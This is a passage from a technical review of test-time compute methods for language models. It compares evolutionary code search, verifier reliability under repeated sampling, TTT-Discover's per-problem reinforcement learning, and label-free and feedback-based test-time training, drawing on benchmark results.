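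The number of attempts is a poor measure of total compute. Many of AlphaEvolve's programs are search programs that run for a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this helps because the compute-heavy language model only has to write the search program, which can then test many candidates with little compute. In ShinkaEvolve's work on agents, scoring one design meant running it three times on 30 questions, with up to ten model calls per question in each run, or up to 900 calls in total. For the training rule, every attempt required training a small language model, which is why the search stopped after 30 attempts.

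### How much the search method matters

On the circle problem, Lange and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the parent program. Always returning to the starting program, as best-of-N does, gave the worst results. Always extending the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, while the weighted rule kept improving.

A broader comparison, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), found much less advantage for the complex system. It gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 each on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematics problems. The first simple method, making independent attempts, did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of their scores, did at least as well on six. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, and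 ShinkaEvolve took about ten. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem and many differences were tiny, so the results don't establish that the simple methods are better, but they do make a large advantage for ShinkaEvolve unlikely at this budget.

Human input to the search made more difference. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle-packing result in all three runs when the prompt was full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered more possibilities, all three methods reached 0.3482. OpenEvolve's circle-packing result also depended on human help. *OpenEvolve* (2025) reports a score of 2.32 after 100 generations. The developer then enlarged the population and rewrote the prompt to suggest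 optimisation techniques, and the winning program used a standard numerical optimiser.

*The Little Scientist* (2026) likewise found little difference between OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and a third system, CodeEvolve, on a prediction task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their programs scored between 0.85 and 0.86 on data kept out of the search. OpenEvolve reached 0.850 after ten evaluations and its best score, 0.862, after about a thousand.

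Showing the model its past work also uses up context. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave OpenEvolve 25,600 attempts, the same number as their best-of-N baseline, its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of context before the model had finished. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a newer system that lets an agent run the whole search itself instead of following a fixed loop. The system periodically clears the agent's context, which saves money and helps the agent find new ideas.

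### Parallel attempts and revision

Without a verifier to score each version, building on earlier work becomes riskier, because a revision can spoil a correct answer. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and revision repairs a share r of its wrong answers but spoils a share d of its right ones. Yang and colleagues give the change in accuracy as

(1 − a) × r − a × d

If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, it raises accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time. Accuracy doesn't change for a model that is right 80% of the time, and it falls by 2.5 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

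Extra test-time compute can make agents perform much worse. Yang and colleagues had Flash review its own work after every two steps of an office-style task, with four times the usual budget. It completed 55 of 160 tasks, compared with 78 without reviews. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made agents keep working until their record reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on search tasks stopped rising once the record reached 112,000 tokens. Feedback from GPT-5, a stronger model, raised the scores but did not remove the limit.

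Lack of variety is part of the problem. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models explore too little when each new solution follows from the last. In the programming contests, ShinkaEvolve's changes similarly stayed close to the solutions it started from. Independent attempts avoid this. In Li and colleagues' tests, going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt by about half. But the agents often failed to recognise the correct attempt, and GPT-5 was generally even worse at it.

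Choosing better among existing attempts can therefore help more than making new ones. In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, and at least one program was correct in 457 of the 500 cases. When each model chose which of its own programs to submit, it submitted a correct one in only 376 cases, partly because it sometimes failed to return a usable choice. Submitting the first program whenever that happened would have raised the total to 437. Submitting the program that passed the most examples from the problem statement gave 453 and cost 12 to 49% less, because no model had to judge the programs.

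These results help explain why evolutionary search can benefit from revision even though revising often makes an unaided agent's solutions worse. The verifier scores every new version and the old ones stay in the database, so a bad revision wastes an attempt but doesn't destroy a good solution.

### Wrong answers that pass

All these methods depend on the verifier, and a verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers puts a limit on what more attempts can achieve. Suppose an attempt is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes anyway with probability w. If the harness accepts the first attempt that passes, and the verifier passes every correct one, the accepted answer is correct with probability

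p / (p + w)

N doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but no more likely that what passes is correct.

For example, suppose 1% of attempts are correct and the verifier passes 1% of the wrong ones. Then w is 0.99%, and an accepted answer is about 50% likely to be correct.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing passes |
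|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 10 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 100 | 44% | 43% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With a perfect verifier, 100 attempts would produce a correct answer 63% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost always would. Verifier errors are a bigger problem on harder tasks. If only one attempt in a thousand is correct and the verifier's error rates stay the same, about 91% of accepted answers are wrong. A large budget therefore adds answers mainly on the tasks where they are least reliable.

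Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to find out which programs worked. Weaker models more often wrote wrong programs that passed the original tests. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers also penalized each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models. The models are now old, but the formula applies to any model.

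It also explains why the simple examples worked so well for Yang and colleagues. If 80% of attempts are correct and a weak test passes 10% of the wrong ones, about 98% of accepted programs are correct. If a model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the same test leaves about 1% of accepted programs correct.

Some verifiers have gaps that no number of attempts can reveal. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a method that checks mathematical answers at a limited number of points. In a run of 20 problems, it passed three wrong answers because the errors lay where it had not checked. Checking more points makes such errors less likely but can't rule them out. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so further attempts cost money but don't add false proofs.

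Noisy scores cause a related problem, because best-of-N favours lucky attempts. ShinkaEvolve chose its mathematics agent from 75 designs on the basis of 90 answers each. If all 75 had a true accuracy of 60% and their answers were independent, the best would still score about 72% by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues tested designs from ShinkaEvolve and from independent sampling more thoroughly, they found no clear difference between the two, and a plain majority vote did better than both.

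Some of the compute budget may therefore be better used for checking. In the example above, about 2% of attempts pass the verifier. If a second check, also with a 1% error rate, is run only on those attempts, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 50% to 99%. A second check that uses ten times as much compute per attempt as the first would add only about a fifth to the total compute used for checking. But the second check has to catch wrong answers that the first one misses. If one person writes both sets of tests and has misunderstood the task, the same wrong answers may pass both.

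## What does training the weights on a single problem buy?

TTT-Discover (Yuksekgonul et al., January 2026) combines state reuse with training on the model's own attempts, so an approach that works once becomes more likely in later attempts.

Reinforcement learning trains the model to solve only this one problem, so it doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else. Only the best solution counts, so a model that usually fails but occasionally finds an outstanding one is more useful than a model that is reliably good.

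### One run, step by step

TTT-Discover treats the problem as an environment. The state is a candidate solution, and the model's action is a stretch of reasoning followed by code. The environment turns the code into a new solution, and a verifier gives that solution a reward, which is zero if the solution is invalid. If the task is to speed up a GPU kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip), the code is itself the new solution, and the reward is inversely proportional to its running time. In the mathematics problems, the environment runs the code for up to ten minutes, and the solution is the list of numbers that the code returns.

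A run repeats four operations 50 times:

1. The system picks eight starting points from its store of solutions.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each one, or 512 in total.
3. The verifier scores the attempts, and the system updates the store.
4. The system adjusts the model's weights once, using the whole batch.

The store needs something to start with. For the mathematics problems this was a set of random functions, for the GPU tasks it was a slow kernel, and for one programming contest it was another AI system's program that was good enough for fifth place.

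### Choosing where to start

The system picks starting points with a version of PUCT, a rule from game-playing programs. Each stored solution s gets a score, and the highest scores win:

score(s) = Q(s) + c × (R_max − R_min) × P(s) × √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the highest reward that any attempt starting from s has reached, or the reward of s itself if the system has not started from s yet. TTT-Discover uses the maximum, rather than the average that game-playing programs normally use, because one excellent result is enough to make a starting point worthwhile.

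The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploring. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards in the store, and c is a constant, set to 1. P(s) depends on the solution's rank. In a store of 100 solutions, P is about 2% for the best and about 1% for the fiftieth, so the fiftieth gets about half the bonus of the best. T is the number of starting points the system has expanded so far, and n(s) is the number of times it has expanded s or a descendant of s. After three expansions, the bonus for s is a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

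### Training for the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, E[R]. For each starting point, TTT-Discover instead raises

J = log E[exp(βR)]

The exponential gives high rewards far more influence than low ones, and β sets how much more. The objective behaves like the average reward when β is close to zero and counts only the best attempt when β is very large.

If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and β is 1.446, the values of exp(βR) are 1, 4.2, 18.0 and 76.5. Their average is 24.9, and the logarithm of that is 3.22. Dividing by β converts this back to the scale of the rewards, giving 2.22. A model that scored 2 every time would have a higher average reward (2 against 1.5) but a lower value on this objective (2 against 2.22).

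Training assigns each attempt a number, called its advantage, which makes the model more likely to repeat the attempt if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. When the goal is to maximize the average reward, the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average reward. TTT-Discover instead uses exp(βR) divided by its average, minus 1, where R is the attempt's reward.

| Reward | Push when training for the average | Share of the total of exp(βR) | Push in TTT-Discover |
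|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 1% | −0.96 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 4% | −0.83 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 18% | −0.28 |
| 3 | +1.5 | 77% | +2.07 |

The attempt with a reward of 2 is better than average, but TTT-Discover makes it less likely. The actual program compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, which raises the best attempt's push to +8.9 and leaves the other three pushes negative.

The system raises β separately for each group until the shares in the third column reach a fixed degree of inequality. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set this at a KL divergence of ln 2 from an even split, which is also the divergence if two of the four attempts each have half the total. In the example, β is 1.446. If the rewards were 1.000, 1.001, 1.002 and 1.003, β would be a thousand times larger and the pushes would be the same. Adjusting β this way helps late in a run, when even good attempts improve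 the solution only slightly and a fixed β would hardly distinguish them. A fixed β large enough for that stage could make early training unstable.

TTT-Discover updates the model using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds two thin matrices to each large one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At TTT-Discover's rank of 32, the two added matrices have about 262,000 in total, or 1.6% as many. A penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

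### What the $500 covers

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on Tinker, a paid training service. They estimate that a run costs $500, assuming the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 16,000 in each attempt. A run has 50 steps of 512 attempts, for a total of 25,600 attempts and 486 million tokens, so the cost is about two cents per attempt, or one dollar per million tokens. The actual cost varies with the task. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in Thought Space*, put one run of TTT-Discover on a packing problem at $283.

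The $500 covers only the Tinker bill. Running and timing the candidate programs costs extra, and the kernels ran on GPUs from another company, Modal. This extra cost could exceed the training cost. If all 25,600 programs for a mathematics problem used their full ten minutes, they would take 4,267 machine-hours. That would cost $1,536 at OpenAI's rate of six cents per ten minutes for a container with four gigabytes. The total would be lower if some programs crashed or finished early.

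### The results

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried. In Erdős' minimum overlap problem, the goal is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that the largest number of pairs with the same difference is as small as possible relative to n. The autocorrelation inequalities are about how a function overlaps with a shifted mirror image of itself. In all three problems, an explicit function proves a bound on an unknown constant, and anyone can check it.

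TriMul and MLA-Decode are kernel competitions, the first based on an operation from the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the second on one from DeepSeek's language models. In the two AtCoder contests, entrants write a program to place a fishing net in one and to plan a factory's upgrades in the other. The denoising task is to remove measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells.

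| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | – | 1,161 |
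| MLA-Decode, first of three machines, microseconds (lower) | 1,654 | – | 2,286 | – | 1,669 |
| AtCoder fishing contest (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | – | 567,062 |
| AtCoder factory contest, millions (higher) | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | – | 848.41 |
| Denoising, blood cells (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Denoising, mouse lung cells (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

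TTT-Discover found a worse bound than AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality and only matched the best known result on circle packing. It also did not beat the best human kernel for MLA-Decode on any of the three machines. The MLA-Decode competition used AMD chips, which the researchers could not rent in large numbers, so they trained on Nvidia chips and hoped the kernels would carry over.

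The kernel results on TriMul are the most impressive. The winning kernel took 15% less time than the best human entry on the H100 chip, and less than half the time on the A100, which the system had not used in training. It combines many small operations into fewer passes over memory, stores numbers in 16 bits and uses the chip maker's library for the large matrix multiplications. The competition's organisers said human entrants had used a similar strategy less thoroughly. They also warned that 16-bit numbers could cause errors in full-scale use.

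Some other margins are very small. In the fishing contest, TTT-Discover started from a program already good enough for fifth place and beat the best human by 65 points out of 567,000. On Erdős' problem, plain sampling also beat AlphaEvolve's record, by more than a third of TTT-Discover's margin. On denoising, OpenEvolve came within 0.01 or 0.02 of TTT-Discover, even though many of its attempts ran out of context.

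The first autocorrelation inequality shows sustained progress more clearly. Plain sampling did not reach the old human record on this problem. Nobody suggested ideas to TTT-Discover during the run. Its early programs got to about 1.510 with standard gradient methods, and later ones got to about 1.504 with linear programming. The final programs reached the record by concentrating on the few constraints close to their limits.

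### Whether the records still stand

Most of these records have since been beaten. Together AI's *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (2026) gave a bound of 0.380871 for Erdős' problem by April, five millionths better than TTT-Discover's. Together AI's agents started from the best earlier solutions, according to *New State-of-the-Art on Erdős' Minimum Overlap Problem*. By late June, *A curated collection of optimization constants*, a public list of bounds, listed 0.380868. In October, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported 0.380862 in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) and improved the first autocorrelation bound to 1.502745. They used the same gpt-oss-120b model as TTT-Discover but kept its weights frozen.

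Jiang and colleagues retimed the TriMul kernels on one H100 setup. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,262 microseconds, compared with 1,131 for K-Search, which uses two frozen frontier models, and 1,129 for their own system. The fastest public entry took 1,128. Part of TTT-Discover's deficit depends on the version of the kernel compiler. With a newer version, its kernel took 1,164 microseconds and was ten microseconds slower than K-Search's.

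In the factory contest, Jiang and colleagues scored 850.08 million. They also list a score of 849.33 million for SimpleTES, which used the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes SimpleTES as a set of parallel refinement runs, each of which builds only on its own past solutions. A smaller model with frozen weights and a simple search therefore beat a larger one that had trained on the problem, though the two systems' budgets may differ.

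### Which part of the method did the work

Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of TTT-Discover one at a time on the TriMul task, keeping the number of attempts the same. The times they report come from their own evaluator, so they differ slightly from the competition results.

| Training objective | Choice of starting point | Best kernel, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always from scratch (best-of-N) | 5,352 |
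| Average reward | Always from scratch | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Always from scratch | 5,274 |
| None | PUCT | 2,061 |
| Average reward | PUCT | 1,986 |
| Entropic, fixed β | PUCT | 1,484 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Usually the best so far, sometimes a random one | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | PUCT (full method) | 1,203 |

The researchers call the log E[exp(βR)] objective "entropic". Training without state reuse made the best kernel only 1.5% faster than plain sampling. Reuse without training made it 2.6 times faster, and adding the full training method to reuse made it another 1.7 times faster. Most of the time saved therefore came from reuse, but the frozen model's best kernel still took 2,061 microseconds, which is slower than the best human kernel. Adding training reduced that to 1,203 microseconds, which is faster than the human kernel.

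Training with the ordinary objective, average reward, improved on frozen reuse by less than 4%, so almost all the benefit of training on this task depended on favouring the best attempts. With a fixed β, the kernel was still slower than the best human one.

A likely reason training needs reuse is that a model starting from scratch can learn only from what it can write in one go. With reuse, it practises improving kernels that are already fast, and the examples get harder as it improves them.

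These figures come from a single run of each version on one problem. Reuse clearly helps on TriMul, since every version with it was more than twice as fast as every version without it. The difference between 1,203 and 1,329 could be due to luck, because one good kernel found early in a run can become the starting point for everything after it. Results from one kernel task also don't establish how much training adds in mathematics or biology. The comparison may also favour the full method, because the researchers did not retune settings such as the learning rate or batch size for the other versions.

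### ThetaEvolve at a similar budget

Two months earlier, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) had combined evolutionary search with training in *ThetaEvolve*. They repeated their main experiments three times. ThetaEvolve picks starting programs from a database of up to 10,000 and trains with GRPO, a standard method that rewards attempts that score above their group's average. It also penalises attempts that merely copy a program in the database.

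A run with an 8-billion-parameter model makes 33,280 attempts (65 steps of 512), compared with 25,600 for TTT-Discover. The table gives the average over three runs. The Hadamard task is to maximize the determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix whose entries are all +1 or −1.

| Problem | Frozen, 65 steps | Frozen, 100 steps | Trained, 65 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63542 | 2.63595 | 2.63598 |
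| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9411 | 0.9418 | 0.9444 |
| Third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.5498 | 1.5491 | 1.5210 |
| Hadamard (higher) | 0.5500 | 0.5515 | 0.5696 |

Training beat the frozen model on all four problems, even when the frozen model had 54% more attempts. Results from a smaller model were consistent with the TriMul results. When every attempt started from the original program, training did worse than a frozen model that could reuse earlier solutions.

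Wang and colleagues also found that some of what the model learned carried over to other problems. After they trained the small model on circle packing and froze it, it did better on average than the original model when used to search on other problems. If this holds more widely, the cost of training on one problem could be spread across later ones. TTT-Discover's cost estimate does not include any such benefit.

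Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with ThetaEvolve using 8-billion-parameter models. TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 on the first autocorrelation inequality, against 1.50681 for ThetaEvolve, and 0.9472 against 0.9468 on the second. It used fewer attempts and a reportedly weaker model. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) later ran both methods three times each with the same 8-billion-parameter model, and TTT-Discover had the better average on all six mathematics problems. ThetaEvolve was clearly better on denoising, scoring 0.72 against 0.65 on the lung cells.

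### Learning against search

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that learning should eventually outperform search. Both improve with more computation, but learning has often overtaken search on hard problems such as Go and protein folding. They also argue that a discovery needs ideas beyond the model's training data, and that the model's own attempts at the problem are the most relevant new data available. They compare a frozen model to a student who can never take in the ideas behind an assignment.

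The comparison with Go has limits. The Go programs learned from enormous numbers of games, applied what they had learned to new games, and kept searching during play. TTT-Discover makes 50 updates, and the training has to improve results enough within a single run to justify the compute it uses.

One argument for keeping the model frozen is that customers usually can't train the strongest models. They would have to train a weaker one, and a frontier model may do better at the start than the weaker one does after training. Frozen models also use less computation, because training on an attempt takes more than generating it. And a model that is already good at using information in its prompt may be able to learn the same lessons from notes.

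Liu and colleagues tested this last possibility. They used TTT-Discover's store and PUCT rule without the training, and had the frozen model keep two sets of notes: practical lessons about what makes programs fail, and ideas that had improved a score. For half of the new attempts, the model also adapted the notes into a specific suggestion for the solution it was improving.

| Problem and model | Reuse only | Reuse and training | Reuse and notes |
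|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős overlap, 8B (lower is better) | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
| First autocorrelation, 8B (lower) | 1.505242 | 1.50525 | 1.504329 |
| Second autocorrelation, 8B (higher) | 0.944771 | 0.9472 | 0.949248 |
| Erdős overlap, 120B (lower) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation, 120B (lower) | 1.505966 | 1.50287 | 1.502745 |
| Second autocorrelation, 120B (higher) | 0.953682 | 0.9591 | 0.960784 |

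Notes did best in every row. With the 8-billion-parameter model, they also took about half the running time of training and 83 to 85% less computation, including the calls for writing and using the notes. With the larger model, training did much better than reuse alone, so the search with frozen weights needed notes to match it.

The size of these differences is uncertain because the training results come from the original paper, not from new runs. When Feng and colleagues ran TTT-Discover three times with an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.380995 on Erdős' problem, compared with 0.380932 in the original paper. That difference is twice the gap between the best and worst 8B results for the problem in the table. Liu and colleagues also tried combining training with notes, which did about as poorly as using neither. The two may interfere with each other, or single runs may vary a lot.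 The evidence shows that notes can rival training on these problems at much lower cost, but not that they produce better solutions.

In their own comparison, Feng and colleagues gave trained and frozen systems the same nominal number of attempts, 25,600, and averaged three runs of each. With 8-billion-parameter models, TTT-Discover beat every frozen search on all six mathematics problems, but mostly by tiny margins, such as 0.9463 to SimpleTES's 0.9458 on the second autocorrelation inequality. On the lung-cell data, TTT-Discover scored 0.65, while SimpleTES scored 0.71 and two evolutionary systems scored 0.68 and 0.69. With 14-billion-parameter models, TTT-Discover won narrowly on denoising and lost to SimpleTES on the Hadamard task. The frozen systems also had less computation, because the number of attempts doesn't include the computation used for training.

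CURIO modifies TTT-Discover. Its designers suspected that favouring the best attempts so strongly could make the model abandon promising ideas too early, so they added a small reward for unexpected choices of words or code. This improved the average result on five of the six mathematics problems at every model size they tried. On the Hadamard task with a 235-billion-parameter model, it raised the score from 0.785 to 0.928. Training can therefore achieve better results than TTT-Discover's with this number of attempts.

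Training can also be combined with a stronger frozen model. Jiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter adviser to suggest changes, while GLM-5.2, a much stronger frozen model, wrote the programs. On the packing problem, which scores how densely a program packs irregular pieces, the pair scored 91.9 out of 100, compared with 84.9 when the adviser was also frozen. The small model scored only 41.6 when it was trained to write the programs itself. On TriMul, training the adviser made the kernel only 2.5% faster.

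The combined method can also cost less. With gpt-oss-120b writing the programs, it scored 83.2 on the packing problem for about $120, while TTT-Discover scored 83.7 for $283. It cost less because it made 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600, although each attempt cost about three cents instead of one.

None of these comparisons gives a trained open model and a frozen frontier model equal dollar budgets. At the prices given earlier, an attempt that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 16,000 costs about 17 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol and 66 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra. $500 therefore covers about 3,000 attempts with Sol or 750 with Astra, compared with 25,600 with gpt-oss-120b, including training. To match the trained model, Astra would have to achieve as much in one attempt as gpt-oss-120b does in about 34. That is plausible for tasks where the weaker model rarely writes a working program, but less so for the mathematics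 problems, where small models already come close to the records. Slow or expensive verifiers favour the frontier model further, since it makes fewer attempts.

### Why the rewards have to be graded

TTT-Discover works only if the verifier scores slightly better attempts higher than slightly worse ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit the method to continuous rewards for this reason, and call extending it to pass-or-fail tasks the most important next step.

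Suppose a verifier only passes or fails each attempt, and one attempt in 1,000 passes. About 94% of groups of 64 attempts will contain no success. All the rewards in those groups are zero, so every push towards or away from an attempt is also zero, whatever the value of β. The store doesn't help either, because PUCT can't rank one failed solution above another. If one correct answer is enough, the first success ends the search before the model can learn from it.

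## Can the weights be trained with far fewer attempts?

TTT-Discover learns from the scores of 25,600 attempts. A score gives little information, and a failing grade gives almost none, so training with far fewer attempts requires a more informative signal. Researchers have tried worked examples that come with the task, agreement among the model's own answers, feedback on failures, and corrections from a person.

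### Worked examples that come with the task

The original ARC puzzles include their own training data. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Because each pair includes the correct answer, a model can train on the pairs before it makes any attempt.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, did this in three steps:

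1. They turned each puzzle into many practice puzzles. If a puzzle has four pairs, the model can see three and predict the output of the fourth, which gives four practice puzzles. Rotating or flipping the grids, swapping colours and reordering the pairs gives many more, and the researchers used up to 250.
2. They trained a separate set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, for every puzzle.
3. The adapted model answered several rotated and flipped versions of the real question, and a vote picked the two answers to submit.

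On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. The voting in the third step accounts for part of this gain, and the model had already been trained on a large set of artificial puzzles. In tests, a smaller model solved 55% fewer puzzles when trained without the rotated, flipped and recoloured versions, and 24% fewer when all puzzles shared one adapter. The puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so training on one can interfere with another.

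The method also worked on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 text-based reasoning tasks. With ten solved examples per task, accuracy was 50.5% when the examples were only in the prompt and 57.8% when the model also trained on them. A shared adapter did better than separate ones here, since the instructions identify each task. Training lowered accuracy on one task, evaluating true-or-false expressions, from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that training helps more with finding a pattern than with step-by-step calculation.

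This kind of training needs no scored attempts, but it needs suitable solved examples, which an open research problem or an unfamiliar game doesn't provide.

### Agreement among the model's own answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the correct answers with a vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the model, with a reward of 1 for an attempt that matches the label and 0 for one that doesn't. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 12.9% to 40.2%. After training, a single answer was more accurate on average than a vote among 64 answers from the original model.

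TTRL saves labels, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts. The AIME run made 80 passes through the questions, with 64 answers per question on each pass, for a total of 5,120 attempts per question. On a larger and easier set of 500 problems, ten passes took 640 attempts per question.

At first, the vote picked the correct answer on only 37% of the AIME questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how scattered the wrong answers were. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten attempts produce 7 once, 12 twice and seven other numbers once each. The vote picks 12, so the two 12s are wrongly rewarded and the 7 wrongly earns 0. The seven other answers correctly earn 0, so only three of the ten rewards are wrong.

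But training makes only the two attempts that answered 12 more likely, so a high share of correct rewards doesn't mean the model is learning to answer this question. Most of the improvement probably comes from questions where the vote is right, and then carries over to others.

The danger is greater when the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% of the time and various others 25% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer, then after three rounds the model gives that wrong answer 84% of the time and the right one 9% of the time. Taking more votes makes this worse, because the wrong answer is then more likely to win.

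*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and uses an outside tool to correct popular wrong answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when the majority is clear, which helps with close votes like the one above but not when most attempts make the same mistake. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), that case is especially relevant to complex reasoning.

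TTRL also improves accuracy less on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a small model separately on five levels of difficulty, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7-billion-parameter model got slightly worse. Agreement is thus least useful on unfamiliar tasks, where the model is least accurate to begin with.

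### Feedback on failures

An error message tells a model much more than a failing grade. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages to train a model on one programming problem at a time. The method, which they call Test-Time Self-Distillation, repeats five steps:

1. The model writes 16 programs for the problem.
2. The harness runs each program and returns the result, for example a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it.
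3. The system shows the same model the problem again, this time with the feedback. The model doesn't write a new program. The system only calculates how likely each token of the old program is now that the model has the feedback.
4. The system compares these probabilities with the ones the model gave without the feedback.
5. It changes the weights so that the model without the feedback predicts more like the model with it.

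The updated model writes the next 16 programs. Its prompt again contains only the problem, and what it learned from earlier failures is now in its weights.

A small example shows how precise the signal is. A user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this in the prompt, the model finds the "+ 1" much less likely, while the rest of the line hardly changes. The push on each token is

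log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

If the probability of "+ 1" falls from 60% to 6%, the push is log(0.1), or −2.3. A token whose probability stays the same gets a push of zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push every token of the failed program equally.

The full method applies this to the likely alternatives at each position as well as to the token the model wrote. It minimizes the sum, over all positions in the program, of

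KL(prediction without feedback ‖ prediction with feedback)

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Each update treats the prediction with feedback as a fixed target. Otherwise the model could close the gap by learning to ignore the feedback.

This is why the method, unlike TTT-Discover, works with pass-or-fail rewards. Even when all 16 programs fail and earn zero, they can produce 16 different error reports, each pointing to different tokens.

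Training can also work when the model can't fix the program itself. When Hübotter and colleagues had the original model write a new program with the feedback in its prompt, it failed every time on 78% of the problems. Its judgements of individual tokens were still good enough that many updates based on them led to solutions.

The method was tested on contest problems from LiveCodeBench that an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, rarely solved. The table gives the chance of finding a solution within 2,750 attempts.

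| Problems | Best-of-k | Feedback kept in the prompt | Test-Time Self-Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 very hard | 41.5% | 35.6% | 53.2% |
| 19 hard | 72.3% | 68.4% | 78% |

Best-of-k is the same method as best-of-N. On the very hard problems, self-distillation reached a 22% chance of success with about a third of the attempts that the other two methods needed. On the hard problems, it reached 67% with 2.4 times fewer attempts. It also solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved, first succeeding after 321 attempts.

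Nine problems are a small sample, and the researchers kept only those that at least one method had solved. The comparison with prompting may also be outdated. The prompt could hold 32,000 tokens and filled up after roughly 800 to 1,000 attempts, and the harness then began dropping the oldest feedback. Current models can hold up to a million tokens.

Self-distillation also depends on what the feedback contains and how well the model uses it. A verifier that returns only "wrong" gives the model little to learn from. When Hübotter and colleagues trained on many problems at once, self-distillation clearly beat reward-only training for larger models but did worse for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

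### Training during an agent's run

An agent produces a lot of text in a single run, so it could train on that text without further attempts. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) update a private adapter after every five moves. The training text is the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation, or a summary of the run so far. The model learns to predict this text without a score or correct answer, and the system resets the adapter when the run ends.

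An agent that is stuck writes the same things again and again, and training on them could make it more stuck. The system therefore gives repeated text less weight. If f is the number of times a three-token sequence has appeared in earlier training text, its tokens get the weight

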